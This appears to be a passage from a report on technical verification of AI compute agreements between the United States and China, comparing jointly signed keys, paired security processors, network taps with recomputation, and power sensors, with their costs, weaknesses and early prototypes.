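The holders can sign without putting the key back together. In the example, the first holder uses 2 × 12 as sk_A, the second uses −17 as sk_B, and they follow the same four steps.

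Anderson describes more elaborate versions for nuclear weapons, in which three generals, or two generals and a minister, can reconstruct a firing code. These schemes need careful rules as well as mathematics. For example, when a commander dies, the deputy must not end up with both halves of a key.

Between rivals, a rule that only counts how many states agree is risky because three allies could form a majority. It is safer to require both rivals to agree and let each one split its share among several of its offices.

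| Arrangement | Who can be absent | Who could sign a false certificate |
|---|---|---|
| Two states, both required | Nobody | Both states together |
| Any three of five states | Any two states | Any three states |
| Two states, both required, each with any two of its three offices | One office in each state | Both states together |

The last arrangement can still produce signatures if a fire in Washington and a power cut in Beijing happen on the same day, and neither state can sign alone. Either government can still block signing by refusing to take part.

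### Why split keys do not suit the chips themselves

Joint signing is practical for keys that people use rarely. If firmware expires every three months, the states have to sign about four new versions a year. A root authority signs even less often. In a chip factory, the states could approve one hash covering thousands of device certificates instead of signing each one.

A log is different because each chip has to sign constantly and without outside help. If Washington and Beijing shared the signing key, a cluster that writes 240,000 entries a day would need an answer from both for every signature. A broken cable would stop the log, and a data centre with no outside connection could not keep one.

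Producing 240,000 signatures a day, or fewer than three a second, would take little computing power, but a government server thousands of kilometres away cannot verify whether an entry is true. If the Prover extracted the chip's part of the key, it could submit false entries and the server would complete the signatures. The server's contribution would prove only that it had received the entry by a certain time, and a signed receipt for the day's hash already proves that.

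### Two processors that sign the same entry

A second witness has to be next to the chip. Aarne and Petrie suggest that each bloc design and make its own security processor to the same specification, and that everything pass through both processors. In one version, the device locks if their outputs differ. Petrie and Aarne compare a similar idea to lock-step, a safety-engineering technique in which several processors run the same instructions so that a mismatch reveals a fault.

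For a log, both processors could receive the same data, write the same entry, eₜ, and sign it:

σ_A = Sign(d_A, eₜ) and σ_B = Sign(d_B, eₜ)

Here d_A and d_B are two complete, independent keys, not parts of one key. The Verifier accepts the entry only if both signatures are valid. This is a simple way to apply Simmons's principle that each side should have to trust only its own contribution.

Suppose the United States is checking a Chinese data centre. An American company that kept a copy of d_A could not fake a violation, because it could not produce the Chinese processor's signature. Likewise, a Chinese company that kept a copy of d_B could not fake compliance without the American processor's signature.

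The second signature adds much less protection against theft. The Prover may be able to get d_B from its own country's manufacturer, in which case it would have to extract only one key per device, as before. That key is in the American processor, which the Prover has in its building. But American engineers would have designed that processor, and they have a strong reason to make extraction difficult.

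#### Making the entries agree

Two independent processors will not produce identical entries unless they coordinate. Their clocks will differ slightly, for example. One processor could propose a time, and the other could accept it if it was within a second of its own clock.

Choosing when to take each memory snapshot is harder, because the Prover's own processor could warn the Prover of a fixed schedule. The two processors could instead decide every minute whether to take one. Each sends a hash of a new random number, then reveals the number, and they take a snapshot at once if a hash of the two numbers falls below an agreed limit. A limit that gives a 1 in 14,400 chance each minute would produce one snapshot every ten days on average. Neither processor can predict the result. If one reveals its number late or not at all, the other records the failure, because it might be an attempt to avoid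 a snapshot.

#### Keeping the Prover's secrets

The Prover can place its own processor between the foreign processor and the outside world. Because both processors calculate the same entry, the foreign one cannot add extra information to it. If the signature scheme allows only one valid signature per entry, the Prover's processor can also confirm that the signature carries no hidden message. Sending entries at fixed times would prevent the foreign processor from encoding a message in its delays.

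The Prover may also want to withhold part of a genuine record. *Novel Authentication of Monitoring Data* describes a device for warhead monitoring, called the Red Box, that signs sensor data and passes it to the host state. The host can review the data and remove sensitive parts before forwarding it, and the monitoring state can still rely on what remains. An AI chip's processors could similarly hash each field separately with a random number and sign the list of hashes. The Prover could then reveal some fields and keep the rest hidden.

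The Verifier also has secrets, including what it suspects. Campbell and colleagues note that a state's requests for data can reveal its interests, and suggest sending the state extra data it did not request. A Verifier concerned about one week in March could ask for entries from twenty different weeks.

### Two signatures or a majority of three

Requiring two signatures makes the log more fragile, because a fault in either processor interrupts it. Petrie and Aarne also discuss using three processors that settle disagreements by a vote. If each processor has an independent 1 per cent chance of failing in a given year, and nobody repairs it before the year ends, the chance of an interruption that year is about 2 per cent when two processors must both sign. It is about 0.03 per cent with three processors if any two can keep the log running.

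| Design | Devices with an interrupted log, out of 10,000 | Makers that could forge an entry |
|---|---|---|
| One processor | 100 | One |
| Two processors, both must sign | 199 | Both together |
| Three processors, any two must sign | 3 | Any two together |

Three processors are far more reliable, which makes them a good choice if ordinary faults are the main worry, as in an aircraft. But a 2–1 vote shows only which processor disagreed, not which was right. Between rival states, whether the result can be trusted therefore depends on who makes the third processor. If an American ally makes it, the American and allied processors can outvote the Chinese one and report a Chinese violation that never happened.

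The three processors could each sign what they observed, without first voting on the device. The Verifier could treat three matching signatures as strong evidence and two as a reason to inspect. The log would then continue if one processor failed, and it would keep the result of a processor that disagreed with the other two. The states would still need to agree in advance on how many 2–1 results justify an inspection, since that number determines which state has to open a data centre.

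With only two processors, both sides have an equal veto. The United States and China would probably find that easier to accept than searching for a third maker they both trust.

### When one side stops signing

A processor with a hidden off switch could interrupt every log at once. In the design that locks on a mismatch, it could also shut down all the AI chips. Petrie and Aarne warn that using processors from several manufacturers may increase the risk that one compromised processor sabotages the chips. A rival's processor is much less dangerous if it can only withhold its signature than if it can stop a data centre. A device meant for logging should therefore keep running when a signature is missing and record the gap.

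Either side could abuse gaps in the signed logs. The Prover could make its own processor stop signing while the Prover trained a forbidden model. The Verifier could switch off its own processors remotely and accuse the Prover of hiding something. Blaming whichever side made the processor that stopped signing would not be enough, because the Prover can damage the Verifier's processor with a pulse of excess voltage and call it a breakdown.

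The states could use the expected failure rate to distinguish accidents from sabotage. With 199 interruptions a year and three days for each replacement, a cluster of 10,000 devices would lose 597 device-days out of 3.65 million, or about 0.016 per cent. The states could accept this loss without dispute. If 2,000 processors stopped in the same week, inspectors from both sides would examine them, fit spares from a jointly sealed store, and ask the Prover to account for what the chips did in the meantime.

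### When both processors receive the same false data

Two uncompromised processors will sign the same false entry if they receive the same false data, in which case the second signature adds no protection. A Prover could feed them false data by tampering with the connection the processors share, or the AI chip's maker could do so with a hidden circuit.

A logging processor on a plug-in card could read the AI chip's memory through the server's standard expansion slots. Petrie and Aarne caution that a sophisticated attacker may be able to falsify these readings, because they pass through several other components. If each logging processor had its own route to the memory, the attacker would have to falsify both sets of readings, though the data would still come from the AI chip.

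Petrie and Aarne prefer what they call an interlock, in which all data entering or leaving the AI chip has to pass through the security processor. They consider the network card a promising place for it, since other companies can already make replacements. The processor would then receive the data the chip exchanges with other chips directly, without relying on the chip's own reports. It would have to keep up with network traffic, which can reach 800 gigabits per second on NVIDIA's ConnectX-8 network card. If two processors were placed in a row, both would have to handle that speed.

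The processors could also repeat a small, random part of the AI chip's calculations and compare the results. NVIDIA's Blackwell chip has 192 units that do most of its arithmetic. Petrie and Aarne estimate that a security processor would need roughly 1/192 of the chip's computing power to check one of them, so two processors would together need about 1 per cent. These checks would expose a chip that reported one calculation while doing another, if the processors had the true inputs.

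None of these checks would catch a mistake in the shared specification. If the specification listed the wrong region of memory to hash, the two processors' hashes would still match every time. Separate engineering teams can avoid copying each other's programming errors, but both will implement the specification's mistake.

### Third states and collusion

The two-processor design protects the United States and China from each other. According to Aarne and Petrie, other countries can also rely on it if they trust those two not to collude. India, for example, might worry that the United States and China would secretly let each other exceed a training limit that everyone else had to obey. The two could also forge a violation by an Indian company that used the devices.

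Receiving copies of the daily hashes would not help India, since the two makers could falsify the entries before anyone hashed them. India would need its own processor in each device, with a third mandatory signature. This follows Simmons's rule that a forgery should require all the parties, but it becomes expensive as the number of parties grows. In Aarne and Petrie's example, security costs rise from 5 to 10 per cent of the AI chip's price when states duplicate the hardware, which they do not think would rule the idea out. At 5 per cent per processor, five states would add 25 per cent, more than the 20 per cent that Petrie and Aarne roughly guess developers might tolerate with high-level support.

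Smaller states could form a bloc and share one processor. They would have to trust each other's engineers, which is easier for countries that are already allies. A state outside every bloc could check the signatures but would have no particular reason to trust them.

### The enclosure around both processors

The two processors sit in the Prover's building, so they still need an enclosure that both sides trust. In the locking design, the enclosure also has to protect the circuit that compares the processors' outputs. A log with two signatures does not need that circuit, because the Verifier can compare the entries on its own computer. But someone who could open the enclosure undetected could replace the data on the wires or try to extract the rival's key.

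Aarne and Petrie suggest putting one enclosure inside another, each designed and made by a different bloc. An attacker from either bloc would then have to get through an enclosure built by its rival. A second enclosure would make cooling, cabling and repairs even harder.

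## Verification that does not depend on the chip maker's keys

Rival states could monitor the cables leading out of the data centre instead of relying on a chip that they both trust. Cankaya (2026) recommends this in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working draft for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies risks from advanced AI. In this design, no AI chip has to sign anything, and each state relies only on digital hardware that it made itself.

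Nobody can yet prove that a foreign-made chip has no hidden backdoors. Cankaya adds that nuclear arms-control researchers spent three decades trying to build electronics that both sides could trust, and succeeded only with very simple chips. Redesigned AI chips would also take years to reach data centres, whereas the draft aims for a system that states could install in weeks or months.

### Copying the light in a cable

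Data centres exchange data with the outside world as pulses of light in optical fibres. The simplest passive splitter is two glass fibres fused together so that part of the light passes from one into the other. It has no processor or software, so there is nowhere to hide a malicious program. Inspectors can examine it under a microscope, or replace it at short notice and take the original to a laboratory. Splitters, one-way optical links and enclosures are the only parts of the system that both states have to trust.

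A splitter on each link copies the traffic to a network tap, a small device that hashes it. The Verifier supplies the tap and builds it from fixed circuits, which leave an attacker very little to exploit. Cankaya, in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, suggests moving all complicated checks to other computers so that the tap stays simple enough to inspect.

The evidence then passes through these steps:

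1. A request enters the cluster and an answer leaves it. The tap receives copies of both, mixed with everything else on the link.
2. The tap hashes the traffic in groups of packets. It adds no timestamps, because their last digits could carry a hidden message. Each state notes the time when a hash arrives.
3. A splitter on the tap's own outgoing link gives the Prover a copy of every hash. The Prover computes the same hashes from its copy of the traffic, which confirms that the tap has sent nothing else.
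4. The Prover stores the traffic and keeps a manifest, a list of which hashes belong to which piece of work.
5. Later, the Verifier picks random intervals of the record. The Prover feeds the data from those intervals into examination computers inside its own building.
6. The computers compare the data with the hashes, repeat the computation, and test whether it followed the rules.
7. If the computers agree, they release a short finding. For a violation, this could be just the hashes of the suspicious data.

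The Verifier challenges intervals because a single hash rarely covers a whole file. It can also recheck old records with better software, so a Prover that cheats today could be caught later.

If the Prover can't produce data that match a hash, it fails the check. A recomputation that gives a different result is harder to interpret, because the cause could be a false declaration or a technical fault.

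### Who supplies and trusts each device

| Device | Who supplies it | Who relies on it | How the other side limits it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optical splitter | Either state | Both | Inspects it |
| Network tap | Verifier | Verifier | Recomputes every hash |
| Relay on the tap's outgoing link | Prover | Prover | Compares what enters with what leaves |
| Examination computers | Prover, Verifier and a third party, one each | Each relies on its own | Releases nothing unless the outputs match |
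| Fast AI chips for recomputation | Any maker | Nobody | Withholds the expected answer from them |

A malicious tap could send correct hashes and still hide a message in their timing or in the properties of the light. The Prover's relay removes such messages by converting the light into an electrical signal and back again. The Verifier doesn't trust the relay, so another splitter returns a copy of the relay's output to the tap for comparison.

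The Prover can manipulate its own traffic in similar ways. Every network packet has a header containing addresses and sequence numbers, and some of these fields can take almost any value. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* proposes a device that overwrites the free fields with random numbers and sends the packets on a fixed schedule. The two states generate these numbers jointly, just as paired logging processors could choose their snapshot times, so neither state can control the result. Both can check the device's output through splitters.

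Recomputing a large model's work takes fast AI chips, which are themselves untrusted. Cankaya proposes that a small, trusted computer give such a chip the inputs but not the Prover's claimed answer. The chip returns its own result, and the small computer compares it with the claimed answer. A compromised chip that does not know the claimed answer cannot fake a match without doing the computation.

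### How much work the Verifier has to repeat

The Verifier checks only a random sample of the records. The arithmetic is the same as for inspecting a sample of chips. If 0.1 per cent of the records are false, 3,000 checks have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one. The number of checks needed does not depend on the size of the cluster. In Cankaya's example, 200,000 GPUs answer about 17 billion requests a day, and 3,000 checks would cover one request in 5.7 million.

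Sampling is much less likely to catch small violations. If only 1,000 of those 17 billion requests broke the rules, 3,000 checks would have about a 0.02 per cent chance of finding one.

#### Why the recomputation should be exact

AI chips round numbers as they add them, so the same calculation can give slightly different results when the order of the additions changes. A Verifier that tolerates such differences also gives the Prover room to hide data in a model's answers. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* puts this room at about 0.1 bits per token, a token being a word or part of a word. If 200,000 GPUs each produce 2,000 tokens a second, the hidden channel carries

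200,000 × 2,000 × 0.1 = 40 million bits per second

At that rate, the Prover could leak a one-terabyte model in under three days. This is a worst case, in which every GPU is busy and the Prover controls all the outputs. It is still by far the largest leak the paper identifies; faked hardware failures could leak only about 1,000 bits a day.

To close this gap, the Prover would record everything that affects rounding: the type of chip, the exact weights, the software versions, how the chips divided the work, and how many requests they processed together. A different type of computer could then reproduce the original arithmetic exactly. Cankaya has demonstrated this for Qwen3 4B, a small language model.

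An expert interviewed by Baker and colleagues warned that imitating an AI chip in this way costs about 10,000 times as much as running it. Random sampling makes this affordable, because 3,000 checks a day would cost 10,000 × 3,000 / 17 billion, or about 0.18 per cent, of the cost of the fleet's own work.

*Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration* describes a similar design that measures how much unexplained information the outputs could carry instead of requiring an exact match. The Prover must show that a permitted computation predicts its outputs well. If that computation gives a token probability q, the token can carry about log₂(1/q) bits of unexplained information, which is 1 bit for q = 0.5 and 0.014 bits for q = 0.99.

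#### What the taps leave unmonitored

Taps on the outside links make it hard to get the results of a forbidden computation out of the cluster, but they do not prevent the computation itself. A Prover could secretly train a model inside the cluster, but it could not explain a large file of weights leaving the building, and answers from that model would not match a recomputation with a permitted model. A result as short as a yes or no could still get out undetected.

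Training is harder to monitor. When a finished model answers requests, the monitored unit can be as small as a few hundred chips. Chips that train a model together exchange far more data, so the monitored unit may have to be the whole cluster. Taps between the chips would show more, but Cankaya expects they could copy only random samples of such fast traffic.

#### False alarms

A state that wants to cheat secretly has to escape detection every time. Cankaya argues that it will not try if the chance of detection, multiplied by what it would lose if caught, exceeds what it would gain. Deterrence works only if an alarm is convincing, and ordinary faults cause false alarms here, as they do with checks on chips. If one honest recomputation in 10,000 failed, 3,000 checks a day would produce a false alarm about every three days, and a Prover that falsified one record in 10,000 would only double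 that rate.

### Custody problems that remain

#### The keys on the taps

This system does not need NVIDIA's keys, but it adds new ones. Cankaya suggests that the taps sign their hashes so that the Prover cannot drop any on the way to the Verifier, but leaves the details open. The Verifier makes the taps in its own country, so no foreign company has had a chance to copy their keys. But the taps then spend years in the Prover's building. If the Prover extracted a tap's key and reached its cable, it could replace the tap's hashes with hashes of invented traffic.

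The Verifier can also misuse its own tap's key. It could sign a false hash, claim that the tap sent it, and demand data that never existed. Daily receipts signed by both states would prevent this but, as with a chip's log, they would not protect anything recorded after a key is stolen.

#### Control of the examination computers

The examination computers handle the Prover's weights and customer data in readable form, and one of them belongs to the Verifier. Cankaya warns that leaking even a few bits could matter. Since a deliberate fault can signal one bit, the states would have to agree on how many faults to tolerate.

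No finding leaves the room unless the computers agree, so a state could block a finding by making its own computer disagree. Disagreement would trigger an investigation, but the draft does not define that investigation. Similarly, if both states must sign an inspection program before the computers run it, the Prover can refuse to sign one that would catch the Prover cheating.

Zero-knowledge proofs could eventually replace these computers. Such a proof shows that the Prover knows secret data w for which

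C(x, w) = y

without revealing w. Here C is an agreed computation, x its public input and y its public output. Cankaya cites a system that needed 803 seconds on one NVIDIA A100 to prove a single pass through a model with 13 billion parameters. At that speed, 100 GPUs could prove about 11,000 requests a day. If every proof succeeded, the Verifier could be 95 per cent confident that fewer than 0.028 per cent of requests broke the rules. Proving the exact rounding of an AI chip is still an open problem.

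#### Guards and hidden channels

The states would have to monitor who enters the data centre, what equipment they touch, and whether anyone moves the taps' cables. Cankaya accepts this monitoring as unavoidable for the foreseeable future, and lists secure installation and power supply for the taps among the unsolved problems. A Verifier therefore has to trust guards, who may have to watch a building for years, instead of a chip factory.

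The guards also have to ensure that no traffic bypasses the taps. A server can send signals by radio, through its power cable, or by changing its temperature. Cankaya considers radio and power lines the most serious channels and proposes jamming radio signals and filtering the power lines. The aim is to keep hidden channels below a few thousand bits per second, since eliminating them is unrealistic. At 1,000 bits per second, sending out a one-terabyte model would take about 250 years.

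#### Finding the chips

A reader of the draft's online version objected that the states would still need a chip-tracking method that both trust, because without one a government and its companies could build a data centre that the Verifier knows nothing about. The draft's author agreed that this problem is very important and has to be solved first, but treated it as out of scope and thought the solutions were more political than technical.

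The concession is large. If the chips smuggled into China stayed undeclared, neither perfect taps everywhere else nor signed logs from other chips would reveal what the smuggled chips did.

### What a log from inside the chip adds

Baker and colleagues make the best case for keeping on-chip logs. Firmware can read a chip's code, data and weights directly, while a device outside the chip has to infer them from traffic or electricity use. The researchers expect on-chip evidence to leave the smallest margins of error in the long run.

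Small errors will matter more over time, because a dangerous model needs fewer chips as training methods improve, and data centres keep growing. An error of 1 per cent hides 1,000 chips in a fleet of 100,000, but 10,000 in a fleet of a million. Baker and colleagues therefore think outside monitoring best suits the early years of an agreement.

The drawback is that the supplier problem remains unsolved, because the chip that does the work also attests to it. A permanent flaw in the security features could also force owners to replace their chips. Replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

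### Sensors that measure electricity and heat

Analog sensors measure physical quantities such as power use, temperature and electromagnetic signals. The Verifier adds up the computing that the readings imply and compares the total with the work the Prover has declared. Baker and colleagues list several warning signs: the declared work runs more slowly than it should, the chips draw more power than that work needs, or the pattern of the readings doesn't match the work.

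Suppose the Prover declares a training run that took 100 days, and the Verifier's engineers calculate that it should have taken 80. The Prover could have spent the other 20 days on a hidden run, or its software could be inefficient. The Verifier needs a good model of how fast each kind of work can run, and researchers have not yet built one that holds up against deliberate deception.

If an estimate of computation based on power use is 10 per cent too low, the operator of a cluster of 100,000 H100s could hide the work of 10,000 of them. At 40 per cent of their top speed, 10,000 H100s perform about 3 × 10²⁵ operations in 90 days, enough for a major training run. Sensors alone are therefore not enough to enforce a limit of 10²⁵ operations on a cluster of this size.

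### How independent the layers are

Baker and colleagues recommend combining on-chip logs, network taps and analog sensors with three methods that rely on people: whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence. They call these six layers "largely independent" and argue that any one of them, fully implemented, could verify compliance alone. The table shows whether that claim holds for the three technical layers.

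| What goes wrong | On-chip log | Network taps | Analog sensors |
|---|---|---|---|
| The maker kept copies of the chips' keys | Fails | Works | Works |
| A hidden radio link bypasses the taps | Works | Fails | Works |
| A forbidden run uses as much power as the declared one | Works | Works | Fails |
| An attacker controls the examination computers | Fails if they check the log | Fails | Fails if they analyse the readings |
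| Corrupt guards let the Prover alter equipment | May fail | Fails | Fails |
| The Prover hides a whole data centre | Fails | Fails | Fails |

The layers do not share a dependence on the chip maker, which is the most useful kind of independence here. They are much less independent of each other when they share guards, examination computers or a list of declared chips.

A weakness shared by all the verification layers makes it much more likely that they all miss a violation. Suppose each of three layers has a 20 per cent chance of missing one. If their failures are independent, the chance that all three miss it is 0.2³, or 0.8 per cent. If half of each layer's failures come from one shared weakness, the chance rises to about 10 per cent.

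States could reduce the overlap by analysing the taps' data and the sensors' readings on separate computers, with separate guards. Hidden data centres are a harder problem. Baker and colleagues propose tracking chips from the factory until they are destroyed, or building chips and servers that block unapproved work. Locked chips help only after somebody has found the factories that make unlocked ones, and perhaps the older clusters too. For chips that are already hidden, a whistleblower or an intelligence agency is more likely to help than another device in a declared data centre.

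### The options for chips already in service

| | On-chip logs | Network taps | Analog sensors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to deploy | Perhaps soon, if new firmware is enough; years if the chips need replacing | Weeks or months is the goal, once the design is ready | Suitable for existing chips, once the sensors and analysis are ready |
| Cost | Low for firmware; $120 billion to replace four million H100s | Below 10 per cent of the monitored hardware is the goal, ideally below 1 per cent | From one simple sensor per rack to one per chip |
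| Confidentiality | The Verifier gets hashes, but the maker's firmware can read everything | The Verifier gets hashes and findings, but its examination computer reads samples | Readings can reveal how the Prover uses its chips |
| What the Verifier must trust | The maker's keys, firmware and silicon | Its own taps and computers, the guards, and that nothing bypasses the taps | Its own sensors, the guards, and its model of power use |

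For a cluster of 100,000 H100s worth $3 billion, the cost goals for network taps are $300 million and $30 million. Neither figure is an estimate from a finished design. An earlier cost estimate by Cankaya assumes that total traffic is at most about 100 times the traffic from customers' requests, and Cankaya says that researchers still need to measure what enters and leaves a data centre.

Taps are the most promising way to check how existing chips run finished models, provided that the Prover lets in guards and a foreign examination computer. For training, the Verifier would learn less from taps on the outside links and would rely more on sensors and on rerunning segments of the run. An on-chip log would add useful detail even if its signatures were not fully trustworthy, because a Prover that forged the log would also have to make it match the traffic and power readings.

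### Prototypes and tests so far

Many of the parts already work in other settings. Cankaya notes that Deutsche Börse, the German stock exchange operator, uses 60 devices to copy and timestamp trading traffic in Frankfurt. Researchers have also built a device that rewrites packet headers on links carrying 100 gigabits per second. But these systems do not have to protect their results from the owner of the building where they are installed.

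The complete gateway in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* exists only as a simulation, which ran at about 39 megabits per second, some 2,600 times slower than a 100-gigabit link. The simulation was written in Python, a slow programming language, so its speed is a poor guide to how fast dedicated hardware would be. The hardware version has yet to be built and tested against attacks.

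Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*, published in mid-2026, describes a pilot that the engineering firm is building on a rack of NVIDIA H200s. The pilot combines network taps with a recomputation method that tolerates small rounding differences. Amodo has given no measurements from the pilot.

Other teams have tested simpler checks. *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* reports experiments on AI accelerators showing that limiting the connections between groups of chips affects training differently from answering requests. A Verifier could use such limits to obstruct training while leaving a finished model usable. Amodo has built a prototype that applies the limits to individual server trays.

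In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, Tee and Happel identify GPUs by physical characteristics instead of stored keys, which a Prover might extract. Their method recognised up to 100 per cent of GPUs in small-scale tests. Small tests can't show whether it would work for a large fleet. If one in every 1,000 pairs of chips looked alike, each chip would have about 100 lookalikes in a fleet of 100,000.

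Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* describes the most demanding test now planned. Over 18 months, the startup will fit monitoring equipment to two servers with 16 H100s in total, while the servers do real work at a government-funded research institute. The institute's own team of attackers will try to fake attestation reports and power readings, hide network traffic, and tamper with the hardware. They will choose their methods without showing Lucid the plan. The partners will publish failures as well as successes.

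Lucid Computing's targets include estimating how much computation a GPU does from its power use, to within 10 per cent, and detecting when somebody moves a GPU. The system also uses attestation to show which model is loaded, and that part depends on the chip makers' keys. Lucid Computing says that "this is not a treaty-grade verification stack".

No published prototype has been tested against a state-level attacker. According to Lucid Computing, a progress review by Amodo rates recomputation server security, tap installation, and physical security as "not on track", and finds that nobody has begun testing recomputation against attackers.
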